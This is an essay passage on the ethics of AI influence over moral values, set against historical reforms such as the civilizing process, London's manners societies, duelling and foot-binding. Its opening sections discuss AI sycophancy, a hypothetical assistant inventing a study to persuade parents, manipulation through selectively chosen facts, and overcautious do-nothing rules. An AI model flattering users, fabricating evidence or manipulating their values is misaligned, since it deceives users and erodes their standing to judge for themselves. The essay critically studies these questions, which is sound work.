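# When may AI shape people's moral values? What past attempts at moral reform show

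## What it means to shape someone's values, and when that is wrong

People ask AI assistants moral questions along with all their others. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025. Suppose a parent asks an assistant whether it is right to smack a child. A plain no may lead the parent to stop, while a plain yes may settle a doubt the parent would otherwise have kept. A balanced list of considerations presents smacking as something reasonable people disagree about, which is close to a moral position in itself, and some parents will drift toward it. Even a refusal to answer leaves an impression. The assistant's developer therefore cannot avoid influencing parents and can only choose what kind of influence to have.

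Churches, governments, schools and reform societies faced a version of this choice long before computers. From the sixteenth century on, they set out to change how people ate, fought, drank and brought up their children. Some changes lasted, and almost nobody would now undo them. Others met resistance or lasted only while someone enforced them. We need a few definitions to compare these attempts with one another and with what AI systems now do.

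### Values, norms and desires

A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges conduct and ways of living, such as the conviction that nobody should hurt someone weaker. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) adopts a definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who describes values as criteria of choice "which are not merely instrumental". If a parent refrains from smacking a child only because the neighbours might report it, the parent's criterion isn't a value under this definition, because it is just a means of staying out of trouble.

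A desire aims at a single thing and may pass in a minute, as when a tired parent wants the screaming to stop. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes desires from preferences, which compare alternatives, such as sending the child upstairs rather than smacking. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) arranges such motives in layers, from short-term wants to practical goals, then commitments about who one is, and finally values. All the layers operate at once and can conflict. A parent who smacks in a temper may hold values that oppose smacking, and a system that learns only from behaviour would miss them.

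A social norm is a rule of conduct that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. A parent who smacks their child at home but never in the supermarket is following one. What most people do can differ from what most people approve of, so many parents in a town may smack their children even though few defend it. Manners are the norms of everyday behaviour, such as the rule that a child should not interrupt. Moral development is the change in a person's values and moral judgement throughout life. A girl may think at eight that she deserved to be smacked, then decide at thirty, when she has a child of her own, that she did not.

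### The value change problem

Most work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people want, treats what people want as given. The researcher Nora Ammann challenged this in a 2023 workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. Her argument rests on the claims that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how those values change. If so, developers need to avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones.

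A change in what people do is not always a change in what they value. Someone who obeys at gunpoint has changed only their conduct. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, counts three things as real change. A person can replace a value, as when someone comes to think that animals matter morally and gives up meat. They can add one, such as compassion, while still prizing courage. Or they can refine one, as when someone who took honesty to mean not saying false things comes to think it also rules out misleading people with true ones. In each case the person could have changed differently. A child who hates all violence may grow into a pacifist, or into a believer in a strong state that keeps violence down. Ammann's main argument that values are malleable is that people have limited minds and keep meeting situations they had never pictured. They can't already hold a view about something they could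 not represent, so they have to form one.

Ammann accepts that some values are harder to change than others. Malleability conflicts with a stronger view, that every change serves some fundamental value that never changes. On this view, only shallow values change. Someone who wants a yellow box because it has chocolates in it loses interest once the chocolates are gone, but still likes chocolate as much as before. A new love of poetry might likewise be just a better route to pleasure. This view is hard to refute, since one can always posit a deeper constant, but it makes little practical difference. Even if the parent's opinion of smacking rests on an unchanging wish to be a good parent, it still matters how the assistant changed that opinion.

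L. A. Paul's 2014 book gives some of the best support for the claim that people's values are malleable. Paul described transformative experiences, which teach a person what something is like in a way no testimony could, and also change their core preferences. Parenthood is Paul's main example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects many objections to the part about knowledge. For instance, someone who helped bring up a much younger sibling knows a fair amount about parenthood beforehand. These objections don't dispute the change in preferences, which is the part relevant to malleability.

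In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Agnes Callard (2018) describes a slower and more deliberate kind of change, which she calls aspiration. For example, someone takes up wine tasting with only a dim idea of what there is to appreciate, acting on provisional reasons that they will fully understand only later. Callard treats this change as the aspirant's own work. Parents, teachers and lovers "assist, rather than substitute for, the activity of the agent herself". An AI assistant could support that work or replace it.

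Ammann uses two cases to argue that some value changes are legitimate and others are not. In the first, a man who finds jazz boring suspects that he is missing something, listens to it for weeks and ends up loving it. In the second, a woman with no interest in jazz joins a cult that venerates it, and the cult uses psychological pressure and drugs to make her love it. Both end up with the same harmless taste, so the wrong in the woman's case must lie in how she acquired it. Another reason to look at the process of change is that people judge by new standards afterwards, and it is unclear whether the old or the new standards should decide if the change was an improvement.

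The claim that AI can shape people's values has more support now than it did in 2023. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which short conversations shifted moral judgements and the shift persisted for 14 days. Developers can't avoid the problem by aiming at what people would want if they knew more and thought harder. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that this leaves open how a system should assist someone whose informed preferences change.

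### Five tests of legitimacy

If the process matters, what makes a process acceptable? There are at least five answers to consider, and each of them goes wrong somewhere.

Asking whether influence works by argument is a useful but imperfect test of whether it is acceptable. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) define rational persuasion as a transparent appeal to reason, evidence and sound argument. They contrast it with manipulation, which bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, often without their noticing. The test correctly allows an assistant to set out the research on smacking, including its gaps, and let a parent judge it, but not to exploit the parent's guilt. It is harder to apply when an assistant makes only true statements but selects them, for example by citing six sound studies and leaving out four that point the other way.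 Jones and Bergen concede that such selective use of facts may leave no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation. The test is also too strict, because people change their values through friendship, novels and grief, and a two-year-old learns not to bite long before she can follow an argument.

Ammann's own test is self-determination, meaning how far the person directed the change and whether they could slow, halt or redirect it along the way. The test explains the jazz cases and allows for the influence of friendship and novels. It works less well for changes that nobody can undo. A couple cannot reverse becoming parents once their child is born, yet few people would call their new values illegitimate. One could reply that they chose to begin, but the cult member may also have freely chosen to attend her first meeting. Ammann finds another case neither clearly legitimate nor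 clearly illegitimate, that of the man whose video feed fills up with jazz until he is obsessed with it. The man could have closed the app at any moment, but he never decided anything, and the company behind the feed had commercial reasons for keeping him there. Ammann offers the test as a starting point.

Franklin and colleagues look instead to the person's own views about change. People have meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. For example, someone with racist instincts may wish not to have them. People also have what the paper calls preference-change preferences, which are about how their preferences form. On this view, a smoker who asks an assistant to help him stop craving cigarettes has agreed to the change, but an advertiser who creates a craving with subliminal images has no such agreement, however good the product. The test is harder to apply to a man who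 grew up in a closed sect and wants never to hear an outsider's argument. By his own preferences about change, a cousin who hands him a newspaper wrongs him, while the elders who taught him to avoid outsiders' arguments do not. Indoctrination, meaning teaching that leaves the learner unable to weigh reasons against it, can produce such preferences, so the test needs an independent check on where they came from.

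When people say "you'll thank me one day", they are usually judging influence by whether the person will later endorse it. Kanwal and Tran turn this test into a constraint on an AI system. The system may act only in ways that keep the person's dissatisfaction below a set tolerance, where the person judges the whole course of events by the preferences they hold at the end of some period. This works well for schooling, since a child who resents piano lessons may be glad of them at twenty. It also takes regret into account. Sharma and colleagues, for example, found users who had sent personal messages drafted by an assistant and later disowned them with phrases like "it wasn't me".

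But successful brainwashing also produces endorsement, and more thorough brainwashing makes D smaller. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* examines whether, when values change, a decision should be based on the values a person has when making it or those they have when its effects arrive. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist, heir to a fortune, who foresees that wealth may make him lose his ideals. He asks his wife to regard him as someone else if that happens. That later man would no doubt endorse his own opinions. Approval is therefore only weak evidence in favour of an influence, though regret is strong evidence against it.

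Kanwal and Tran add a cap that catches some of these cases. They compare the preferences a person is expected to have under the system with those expected under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The distance between the two at time t, Δ(t), may never exceed a limit δ, and its sum over the whole period may not exceed a budget B. This permits small, slow shifts but rules out a conversion over a weekend. The cap measures how far a person's preferences move but not in which direction, so a system that persuades a man to stop beating his children can use up the budget as fast as one that persuades him to start. Kanwal and Tran themselves call a no-intervention baseline insufficient where existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence.

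Outcomes clearly matter when judging moral influence. If a patient and candid friend argues someone into cruelty, something has gone wrong, even if the person had every chance to walk away and the process passes every test. But a good outcome does not make every method acceptable. Suppose the assistant persuades parents to stop hitting their children by inventing a study showing that smacked children die young. A parent who finds out has reason to distrust everything else the assistant has told them. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) notes more generally that persuasion toward good ends, such as healthier behaviour, may still use manipulative means. Somebody also has to judge whether the outcome is good, and that is usually the party doing the influencing, who seldom doubts that it is.

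None of the five is sufficient on its own, but they fail in different cases, so there is reason to use several together. As a working definition, legitimate influence on someone's values respects their standing to judge, refuse and reverse the change. People still disagree about what this requires in a given case. The definition gives more weight to argument and self-determination than to outcomes. A bad result can still count against influence that was honest, but a good result alone does not excuse dishonesty.

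### Preventing a change can also be wrong

An assistant that never changed anyone's values would pass most of these tests but could still do wrong. Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, argues that people have a moral right to discover, through their own choices, who they will become. Others then have a duty not to interfere when someone decides to migrate, change career or have a child. According to the University of Cambridge's account of the argument, even telling an adult friend not to take a job may violate the right, although weightier considerations, such as preventing a murder, can override the duty. This view is demanding, because much ordinary advice would need a justification. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, by Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald, examines whether the right exists. Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*,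 defends a right to decline transformative experiences. Akhlaghi and Silver can both be correct, because each leaves the decision to the person whose life it affects.

Ammann extends the point to whole societies. A society that systematically kept people away from pursuits that might change them would be authoritarian, even if it never told them what to believe. John Stuart Mill's case for liberty supports this, since people who have often been wrong about morals need room to change their minds again. An AI assistant can obstruct such change in a mild and pleasant way. If it fits every suggestion to a person's existing values, it will rarely introduce people or ideas that might change those values. Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, has the same effect, as when an assistant tells a parent who smacks their child that they are doing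 fine.

Extreme caution does not solve this. Kanwal and Tran discuss a rule under which a system may take an action only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences under consideration. Inaction always meets this standard, so in practice a system following the rule would often do nothing, and the parent would get no help with the question.

### Acceptance and legitimacy

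Acceptance means that people go along with a change or come to approve of it. It is easier to observe than legitimacy, and easy to mistake for it. Sharma and colleagues studied user feedback on conversations with the assistant Claude. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions than to the average conversation. Conversely, an honest campaign can wrong nobody and still meet with refusal or cause backlash, which means that it moves people away from the value it promotes.

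Sharma and colleagues observe that children appropriately defer to their parents and that adults sometimes choose to hand over authority, so deference alone is not a bad sign. They ask instead whether the person ends up with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that do not fit their own values. Neither approval ratings nor the survival of a reform can establish whether that has happened.

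### Five questions for any attempt

These distinctions become usable on real cases, past or present, as five questions.

1. Who chose the aim? Sometimes the people who had to live by a new rule asked for it, and sometimes they had no part in it. With an AI assistant, the developer has usually made the main choices before the parent types a word.

2. By what means? Open argument leaves a person's judgement in charge. Shame, payment, law, force and hidden design put pressure on it or go round it, in very different degrees.

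3. Could people refuse or answer back? The two are separate. A parent can ignore what an assistant tells them, but cannot easily alter what it will tell the next million parents.

4. Did conviction change as well as conduct? For the distant past this is the hardest question, because court records show what people did and only occasionally what they thought about it.

5. What happened when the pressure ended? If the old practice returns as soon as the fines stop, the reform probably changed conduct alone. If the new practice persists, people may have come to believe in it, but habit or a new social norm could also be keeping it in place.

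## Manners and violence in Europe, 1500 to 1800

In 1530 the Dutch scholar Erasmus published a short Latin book that taught boys how to behave. A well-mannered boy, he wrote, blows his nose into a handkerchief rather than his cap or sleeve, and does not reach into the shared dish before everyone else. Erasmus also advised boys to overlook a companion's lapses and, if they had to mention one, to do it kindly and in private.

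Over the next three centuries, Europeans came to feel disgust at much of what Erasmus had warned against. They also became far less likely to kill one another. Many people contributed to these changes, but nobody directed them. In the 1690s, some Londoners attempted deliberate reform through the Societies for the Reformation of Manners, which tried to suppress swearing, drunkenness and prostitution by taking offenders to court. The societies brought tens of thousands of prosecutions but had collapsed by 1738.

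### How outside pressure turned into shame

The sociologist Norbert Elias thought that the change in manners and the fall in violence had a common origin. For *The Civilizing Process* (1939), he read manners books from the thirteenth to the eighteenth century, including Erasmus's, and found that the restraint expected of readers kept increasing. *Norbert Elias, The Civilizing Process* (Linklater and Mennell, 2010) describes in detail his four-step explanation, which begins with armies and ends with table manners.

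The explanation starts with rulers gaining a monopoly of force. An early medieval king paid his followers in land, and every grant gave someone a base from which to defy him. Once enough money circulated, kings could collect taxes and pay officials and foot soldiers a wage. The soldiers made taxes easier to collect, and the revenue paid for more soldiers. A ruler who did not expand risked losing his land to a neighbour, so over the centuries a few large territories absorbed the small ones. Within these territories, nobody could build a fortress or use weapons without the ruler's consent.

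Peace within these territories made trade safer, and people began to specialise. A weaver who sells cloth in a distant town depends on carters, dealers and tax officers he has never met.

In such a society, self-restraint is an advantage. A dealer with a temper loses customers, and a courtier who insults the wrong person may lose his place at court. Elias liked to tell the story of the Duc de Montmorency, who rebelled against the French king in 1632. Montmorency held a strong position but was too impatient to wait for his guns and troops to get into place. He charged the royal army with a few followers, lost, and was beheaded.

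In the last step, people come to feel the pressure as their own. Parents who had learned to hold back for fear of what others would think raised children who felt shame or disgust automatically. Elias noticed that the new rules about spitting and sharing food came before the hygienic arguments for them. Rank helped to spread these feelings, as the middle classes copied the court and the courtiers then refined their manners further to stay ahead.

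If Elias was right, a social norm can become something close to a value without anyone arguing for it. The tests of legitimacy in the previous section fit this case poorly. Neither the people who changed nor anyone else had chosen the change, so they had nobody to question or refuse.

From the late sixteenth century to the middle of the eighteenth, courts and other authorities deliberately pressed ordinary people to live more soberly, rely less on magic and control their sexuality. *Violence and the civilizing process* (Spierenburg, 2001) calls a concerted attempt of this kind a "civilization offensive". Spierenburg, a historian of crime who defends Elias, thinks these efforts account for only part of the difference between a peasant of 1500 and one of 1800. Social and economic changes that no campaigner controlled explain much of the rest.

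### What the homicide figures can bear

The criminologist Manuel Eisner collected homicide estimates for Europe from many scattered studies. Spierenburg summarises the long-term trend as a fall from several dozen killings a year per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages to under one by the middle of the twentieth century. At the older rate, a town of 5,000 would see two or three killings a year. Individual estimates vary widely. Fourteenth-century Florence had about 110 killings a year per 100,000 people, while Sweden's national statistics begin in the mid-eighteenth century at around 0.7, which Spierenburg finds too low to believe.

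Homicide figures this old may be unreliable. In 1758 an abbot named Salvini claimed that Corsica had seen 28,715 killings in 32 years, which is 598 or 747 per 100,000 people a year, depending on the population estimate. The leading historian of early modern Corsica considers the figure meaningless. Salvini wanted to discredit the island's Genoese rulers, who had just taxed firearms and had their own reasons to exaggerate the killings.

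Eisner's material is much better than that, but it still mixes inspections of bodies, the best source for early killings, with court records, which miss some killings and sometimes include attempts. The worst gap is in France, on which Elias had built much of his argument. When Spierenburg wrote, there were almost no French homicide rates from before official statistics began, because French historians had mostly compared violent crime with theft.

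Homicide is also only a stand-in for violence in general, since nobody can count the brawls and beatings of 1500. Spierenburg argues that most killings were fights that went too far, so they give some idea of how much fighting there was. He allows that killings may exaggerate changes in aggression. If men become twice as aggressive, they may start twice as many fights, and each fight may be twice as likely to end in a death, which would make four times as many killings. By the same reasoning, a 49-fold fall in killings would mean only a sevenfold fall in aggression.

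Even so, the change is large, and bad records are unlikely to account for it. The records are much less useful for deciding in which country violence fell first, and a good part of the argument over Elias depends on that question.

### Objections to Elias

Eisner argued that the timing doesn't fit Elias's account, which implies that killing should have fallen first under absolutist rulers. But it fell early in the Low Countries, which had no strong central government, and stayed high in parts of Italy that had plenty of officials and courts. Spierenburg replies that a royal court was only one route to self-restraint, and probably a slow one. The nobles around Louis XIV still carried swords, and they kept the peace because the king made them. Court life improved their conversation more than their control of their tempers. Elsewhere, growing towns and a more varied economy may have done more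 to encourage self-restraint.

This may well be true, but it makes Elias's theory harder to test. If kings, towns and trade can each reduce violence, it is hard to name a pattern that would count against the theory. The Dutch sociologist Nico Wilterdink similarly objected that the growth of states cannot explain the civilizing process if it is also part of that process. Wouters and Mennell (2015), in *Discussing theories and processes of civilisation and informalisation*, answer that Elias never claimed a single cause. Peace encourages trade, trade yields taxes, and taxes pay for the administrators and armies that extend the peace.

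There is better evidence for a more modest claim, that killing stays common where no state controls force. Genoa never gained effective control of Corsica, and France did not during its first century there. Between 1816 and 1850 the island still had 26 to 64 killings per 100,000 people a year. Italy's better-governed states remain harder to explain, because killing continued there even though officials were in place.

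Historians of honour object that earlier violence was less impulsive than Elias supposed. Martin Dinges found that quarrels in eighteenth-century Paris moved through set stages, from verbal threats to gestures and only then to blows, with chances to back down along the way. He sees this as self-control. Spierenburg answers that people can follow a ritual even in a rage, because they learned it long before. Elias probably did exaggerate how impulsive medieval people were, though the number of deaths suggests that people often didn't take the chances to back down. His critics agree with him that the upper classes withdrew from everyday fighting, though not from duels, well before everyone else.

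The anthropologist Edmund Leach wrote that while Elias was forming his thesis, Hitler "was refuting the argument on the grandest scale". But Elias expected civilized restraint to crumble quickly once people lived in fear again, and he described Nazism as a regression into barbarism.

Linklater and Mennell add that a state that wants to win wars must first stop its own people from fighting one another, so peace at home can make killing abroad more efficient. Although a low homicide rate is good evidence that people do not attack their neighbours, it is therefore poor evidence of what they would do under orders.

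Critics have also accused Elias of assuming that history has a direction. He denied that the civilizing process had a starting point, since every society trains its children in some self-control, and he thought the process could reverse. But he ended his book by remarking that civilization is not yet complete, which suggests that he thought it had an end point.

Wilterdink made a narrower version of the charge, about the looser manners that followed the First World War. Elias had refused to count them as a reversal because he thought people by then had enough self-control to relax their manners safely. Wilterdink objected that this argument could explain away any loosening. Wouters and Mennell respond that informal manners demand more self-control, because people have to judge for themselves how far to go. They may be right, but showing it would require evidence of self-control other than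 the manners in dispute.

### The Societies for the Reformation of Manners

In the 1690s, "manners" meant much more than politeness. Craig (1980), in *The Movement for the Reformation of Manners, 1688-1715*, explains that the word covered all the conduct on which people thought social order depended, so blasphemy and Sabbath-breaking were also bad manners. The Protestant William of Orange had displaced the Catholic James II in 1688, and the reformers believed that God had rescued England but might withdraw his protection because of its sins. They wanted magistrates to enforce the laws England already had, not a new moral code.

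English courts relied on victims to prosecute, which made it difficult to punish swearing or Sunday drinking, since neither had an obvious victim. In 1690 a group of churchwardens, constables and residents of Tower Hamlets, east of the City, formed the first society to bring such cases. Another followed in the Strand in 1691, with the declared purpose of reforming manners. London Lives, a history of the city's poor by Tim Hitchcock and Robert Shoemaker, traces the results through court records.

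The Societies relied mostly on informers, and supplied printed warrants with blanks for the name and the offence. An informer filled one in and swore to it before a justice of the peace, and once the justice had signed it, a constable could collect the fine. Grub Street Project's *An account of the Societies for Reformation of Manners* describes a 1701 edition of the Societies' handbook that includes a model register of warrants, so they evidently meant to keep track of the warrants. The accused did not always get a hearing. In autumn 1691 one Middlesex justice, Ralph Hartley, convicted more than 500 alehouse keepers and tradesmen of Sabbath-breaking. His fellow magistrates called his method "a great oppression upon the people", and he lost his place on the bench.

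Some informers were paid a salary. James Jenkins, a jeweller or clockmaker, and Bodenham Rewse, an embroiderer, regularly brought women before the Lord Mayor as "common nightwalkers", often on no better evidence than the women's reputation. Both men also caught thieves for the rewards. To protect informers, the Societies advised them not to work in their own neighbourhoods, and friendly justices kept their names secret when they could. These precautions also meant that strangers with money at stake were now judging people's morals.

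Erasmus had told boys to correct a friend in private, but between 1699 and 1707 the Societies for Reformation of Manners printed yearly blacklists of the people they had prosecuted. The Grub Street Project's *Publications of Societies for Reformation of Manners* records 843 names on the sixth list and 944 on the seventh.

The Tower Hamlets society claimed in 1694 to have punished seven or eight hundred people in two or three years. Official records confirm a surge. Cases of prostitution, drunkenness, swearing and Sabbath-breaking before the Lord Mayor averaged more than 80 a year from 1692 to 1694, up from 16 a year in the previous six years. From the late 1690s to the 1720s, the campaign's informers also used spies and decoys to catch men for sodomy, and some of those men were hanged.

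Daniel Defoe supported moral reform and later joined the society in Edinburgh. But in *The Poor Man's Plea* (1698) he complained that a rich man could reel home drunk unnoticed, while a poor man went to the stocks for it, sometimes on the orders of a magistrate who drank and swore just as much. Defoe wanted the gentry to reform themselves first.

The reformers more or less admitted this common charge. They said that private sins were hard to prove, that the rich were hard to prosecute, and that sins committed in the street offended God more. The risk of lawsuits pushed them further in the same direction. Brothel keepers could afford to sue their accusers, which is probably one reason the reformers turned from the keepers to the prostitutes in 1694.

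### Why support collapsed, and what came after

Lawyers and magistrates did the Societies as much harm as the people the Societies targeted. As London Lives' *Reformation of Manners Campaigns* explains, the law came to require that the accused have a chance to answer and that a charge name a specific act, so a woman's reputation or the street she was walking in was no longer enough. General warrants, which had let constables arrest anyone guilty of a range of offences, failed on similar grounds in 1725, and prosecutions dropped at once. By the 1730s the Societies were bringing a quarter as many prosecutions as in the early 1720s.

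The Gin Act of 1736, which supporters of the Societies had promoted, finally ended them. Anyone who sold gin without a £50 licence faced a £10 fine, half of which went to the informer. In response, Londoners attacked informers at least 57 times and beat at least four to death. They also took informers to court, where 19 of the 63 most active faced charges of perjury or extortion.

In 1738 more than a thousand people besieged the house of a justice who was sheltering two informers. A jury acquitted the alleged ringleader, who told his supporters that the verdict had preserved "the great liberty of mobbing a justice now and then". Magistrates stopped encouraging informers, and some parishes returned the fines. London Lives attributes the campaign's end to the loss of informers and magistrates' support, after growing tolerance of sexual immorality had already weakened it. The Societies' last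 annual report was for 1738.

A new society formed in 1757. It began with pamphlets and turned to prosecution the next year. John Wesley counted 9,596 cases brought by the society up to August 1762. In 1763 the keeper of a supposed brothel won £300 in damages for assault and false imprisonment, and the cost of the litigation effectively ended the campaign.

The next attempt was more careful. In 1787 William Wilberforce, the member of Parliament now better known for opposing the slave trade, helped persuade George III to issue a proclamation against vice. The Proclamation Society that grew out of it used informers sparingly. Its members tried to convince people first, urged magistrates to do their duty, and prosecuted a few prominent offenders as examples. They later turned to inspecting prisons and helping the poor, where they met less opposition.

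The Society for the Suppression of Vice, founded in 1802, revived large-scale prosecution, mostly for Sabbath-breaking, and drew the old complaints about paid agents. It often had to compromise by dropping a case if the accused promised to reform. In 1825 it acknowledged that the government was reluctant to prosecute prostitutes because the public disliked such prosecutions.

### The five questions, put to the Societies

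The reformers who chose the aim were artisans, tradesmen, gentry and noblemen, encouraged by the Crown. Some of the pressure came from lower down. In 1689 the parish officers of St Martin in the Fields blamed local brothels for the growing number of poor people they had to support. The people named on the blacklists had no say in choosing the aim.

The Societies preached and handed out pamphlets, but they relied on fines, the house of correction and public shame. A fine for swearing gives a man a reason to avoid being caught, but no reason to think that swearing is wrong.

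Refusing moral reform was hard, especially for a poor woman, whom a justice could lock up on suspicion. It was easier to object, and Londoners sued, complained to magistrates, lied under oath and threw stones. Much of this was ugly. Only the legal objections deserved to win, and they protected the guilty as well as the innocent.

There is little sign that people's moral beliefs changed. In 1698 Josiah Woodward, who wrote in support of the reformers, announced that lewdness and blasphemy had visibly declined in the streets. Yet Elizabeth Bird came before the governors of Bridewell, the City's house of correction, six times between June 1693 and December 1694. Between 6 and 35 per cent of the people on each yearly blacklist had more than one charge against them.

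After the pressure ended, sexual behaviour moved the other way. By 1800 almost 40 per cent of brides were pregnant when they married, according to The Independent's review of Faramerz Dabhoiwala's *The Origins of Sex*. Too much else had changed by then to call this a backlash against the Societies. The backlash against informers is much better documented. By 1744 "tossed about like a Gin Informer" had become a proverb in London.

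## Customs people could only give up together: duelling, foot-binding and genital cutting

In March 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, fought a pistol duel with the Earl of Winchilsea, who had accused him in a newspaper of scheming to bring Catholicism into every part of the state. Neither man hit the other, and the earl apologised. English law treated killing a man in a duel as murder, and the Catholic Church had condemned duelling since the sixteenth century. The best argument against it, that a duel shows who shoots better and not who was right, was just as old. Many gentlemen accepted this argument and fought anyway, because a man who refused a challenge lost the respect of his equals.

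Duelling was a convention, a practice that each person keeps up because the others do and would suffer for abandoning alone. The Societies for the Reformation of Manners had mostly attacked conduct that people could give up one at a time, such as swearing. With a convention, a reformer may persuade every person separately and still change nothing, because each expects the others to continue.

### How duelling lost its honour

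In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah uses duelling to explain why moral change can come long after the arguments for it. Appiah understands honour as a right to respect from others who share the same code. Governments tried for centuries to suppress duelling by punishing it. In 1627 Cardinal Richelieu had a French count beheaded for fighting a duel in a Paris square in broad daylight, but French noblemen went on duelling. A duel proved a man's courage by putting his life at risk, so the added risk of execution did little to reduce its appeal.

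In Appiah's account, British duelling ended when it became ridiculous. Gentlemen had fought partly to show that they were gentlemen. Once tradesmen began to challenge one another too, and newspapers made fun of duelling, the practice no longer set anyone apart. By the 1850s it had almost disappeared.

Ridicule may not fully explain why British men stopped duelling. French and German gentlemen went on duelling into the twentieth century, so mockery evidently did not work everywhere. In 1844 the British army changed its rules, declaring that an honourable man could apologise for an insult or accept an apology for one. This was also a kind of law, but it changed what counted as honourable, whereas earlier laws had only increased the risks of duelling. British men did not have to stop caring about honour, because they could attach it to different conduct.

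### The convention account

In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, the political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) studied foot-binding, a much crueller custom, to work out how people get into such a trap and how they get out. When a Chinese girl was about six to eight, her family bent her four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and wrapped the foot tightly day and night. The foot grew into a bowed, pointed shape about four inches long. The first six to ten years were extremely painful, and some girls developed ulcers, gangrene or paralysis. The custom began around the imperial court about a thousand years ago and spread down the social scale. By 1835 it affected between 50 and 80 per cent of women, depending on the place.

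Parents bound their daughters' feet mainly to secure them a proper marriage. They believed that no respectable family would accept a bride with natural feet, and because nearly everyone believed this, it was largely true.

An example with invented numbers shows why one family could not stop alone. Suppose that natural feet are worth 2 to a daughter, in health and freedom to walk, and that marriage is worth 10. A share p of families accepts only natural-footed brides, and the rest accept only bound ones. If the daughter meets these families at random, leaving her feet unbound is worth 2 + 10p on average, while binding them is worth 10(1 − p). Natural feet therefore pay when

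2 + 10p > 10(1 − p), that is, when p > 0.4.

If no other family has changed, p is zero, and natural feet are worth 2 while bound feet are worth 10, so parents may bind their daughter's feet even if they hate the practice. If half the families have changed, natural feet are worth 7 and bound feet 5. The remaining families then have a reason to stop binding, and each family that stops strengthens that reason for the others. The custom could therefore last a thousand years and then vanish within a generation.

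Reformers can start with far less than 40 per cent of the country. Suppose fifty families in a city of a thousand families promise one another to leave their daughters' feet unbound and to keep their sons from marrying bound women. They are only 5 per cent of the city, and their daughters would do badly if they had to find husbands in the rest of it. The promise about sons is therefore essential, because it lets each daughter find a husband among the other forty-nine families. She has fewer men to choose from, so suppose that marriage within the group is worth 9 to her rather than 10. Adding the value of natural feet brings her total to 11, which is more than she could ever get with bound feet.

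Teaching people about the harm also helps, though usually not enough by itself. If parents come to value natural feet at 4 instead of 2, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Every family will stop without waiting for the others only when parents value natural feet as highly as marriage. Mackie concludes that a campaign may change minds for years before it changes behaviour, and that reformers should measure their progress by attitudes. This is sensible if the theory is right, but it also makes a failing campaign hard to distinguish from one that is about to succeed.

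Mackie's best evidence that people can be stuck in this way comes from a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students about genital cutting. Sixty per cent of the women thought the practice should end, yet 66 per cent planned to have their own daughters cut, so at least a quarter must have been in both groups. The sample is small and far from typical of Somalia, but these students were the people most likely to have heard the arguments against cutting.

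### Bans and pledges in China

The Manchus, who conquered China in the seventeenth century and ruled it as the Qing dynasty, tried to abolish foot-binding in 1665 with intimidating penalties and failed entirely. Another edict failed in 1847. The example suggests why such bans failed. When everybody else binds, a family that stops gives up 8, so it will obey only if it expects to lose more than 8 by disobeying. If officials catch one family in ten, the punishment has to be greater than 80, the value of eight marriages. Some Chinese also said that small feet distinguished them from barbarians, and an order from foreign conquerors is unlikely to have changed their minds.

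The method that Mackie credits with success began in 1874, when missionaries founded a society for their Chinese converts. Members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The society had borrowed the idea from American pledges to give up alcohol. The pledge suited a congregation because members could see who broke it and could marry among themselves. In 1895 Western women founded the Natural Foot Society in Shanghai to reach the non-Christian elite. A Chinese society set up its headquarters there in 1897 and eventually had 300,000 members. The campaigners explained that the rest of the world did not bind girls' feet, and they argued against the practice in Chinese terms. By 1908 leading opinion had turned against foot-binding, and a committee of Chinese women took over the Natural Foot Society.

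Foot-binding ended quickly in the places that gave it up. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area 125 miles south of Peking, Mackie reports that the rate of foot-binding fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures must describe successive cohorts of girls, because many older women with bound feet were still alive in 1919.

The new republic banned foot-binding in 1912, and this time the law worked in many places, probably because opinion had already turned against the practice. Some of the later enforcement was harsh. In *Cinderella's Sisters* (2005), the historian Dorothy Ko describes how the governor of Shanxi province sent inspectors to examine women's feet and fined those who disobeyed. An inspection might save a six-year-old from years of pain, but it shamed older women and did them little good, because their feet could not regain their natural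 shape and taking off the bandages could also hurt.

It is uncertain how much the societies contributed to the change. Even 300,000 members were fewer than one in a thousand Chinese people. Mackie acknowledges that in the anthropologist Hill Gates's survey of people in the countryside, almost no one reported hearing any campaign against foot-binding. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), Laurel Bossen and Gates draw on interviews with about 1,800 elderly women to argue that binding kept young girls at work. A girl who could not run about would sit and spin or weave, and her family could sell what she made. When factories produced cheaper thread and cloth, families lost their reason to keep girls sitting at this work.

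Mackie thinks the two explanations are compatible, and the worked example supports him. If a bound girl's handwork is worth 2 to her family, which cancels out the advantage of natural feet, the share of families that must agree before the rest follow is 0.5. When factories make her work worthless, that threshold drops to 0.4. Mackie also notes that general modernisation came too late to explain the change. Chinese cities had largely abandoned foot-binding by 1912, but parents still arranged more than half of urban marriages between 1900 and 1938. The societies probably deserve a good deal of credit in the cities, but less in the villages, where most Chinese people lived.

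### From China to Senegal

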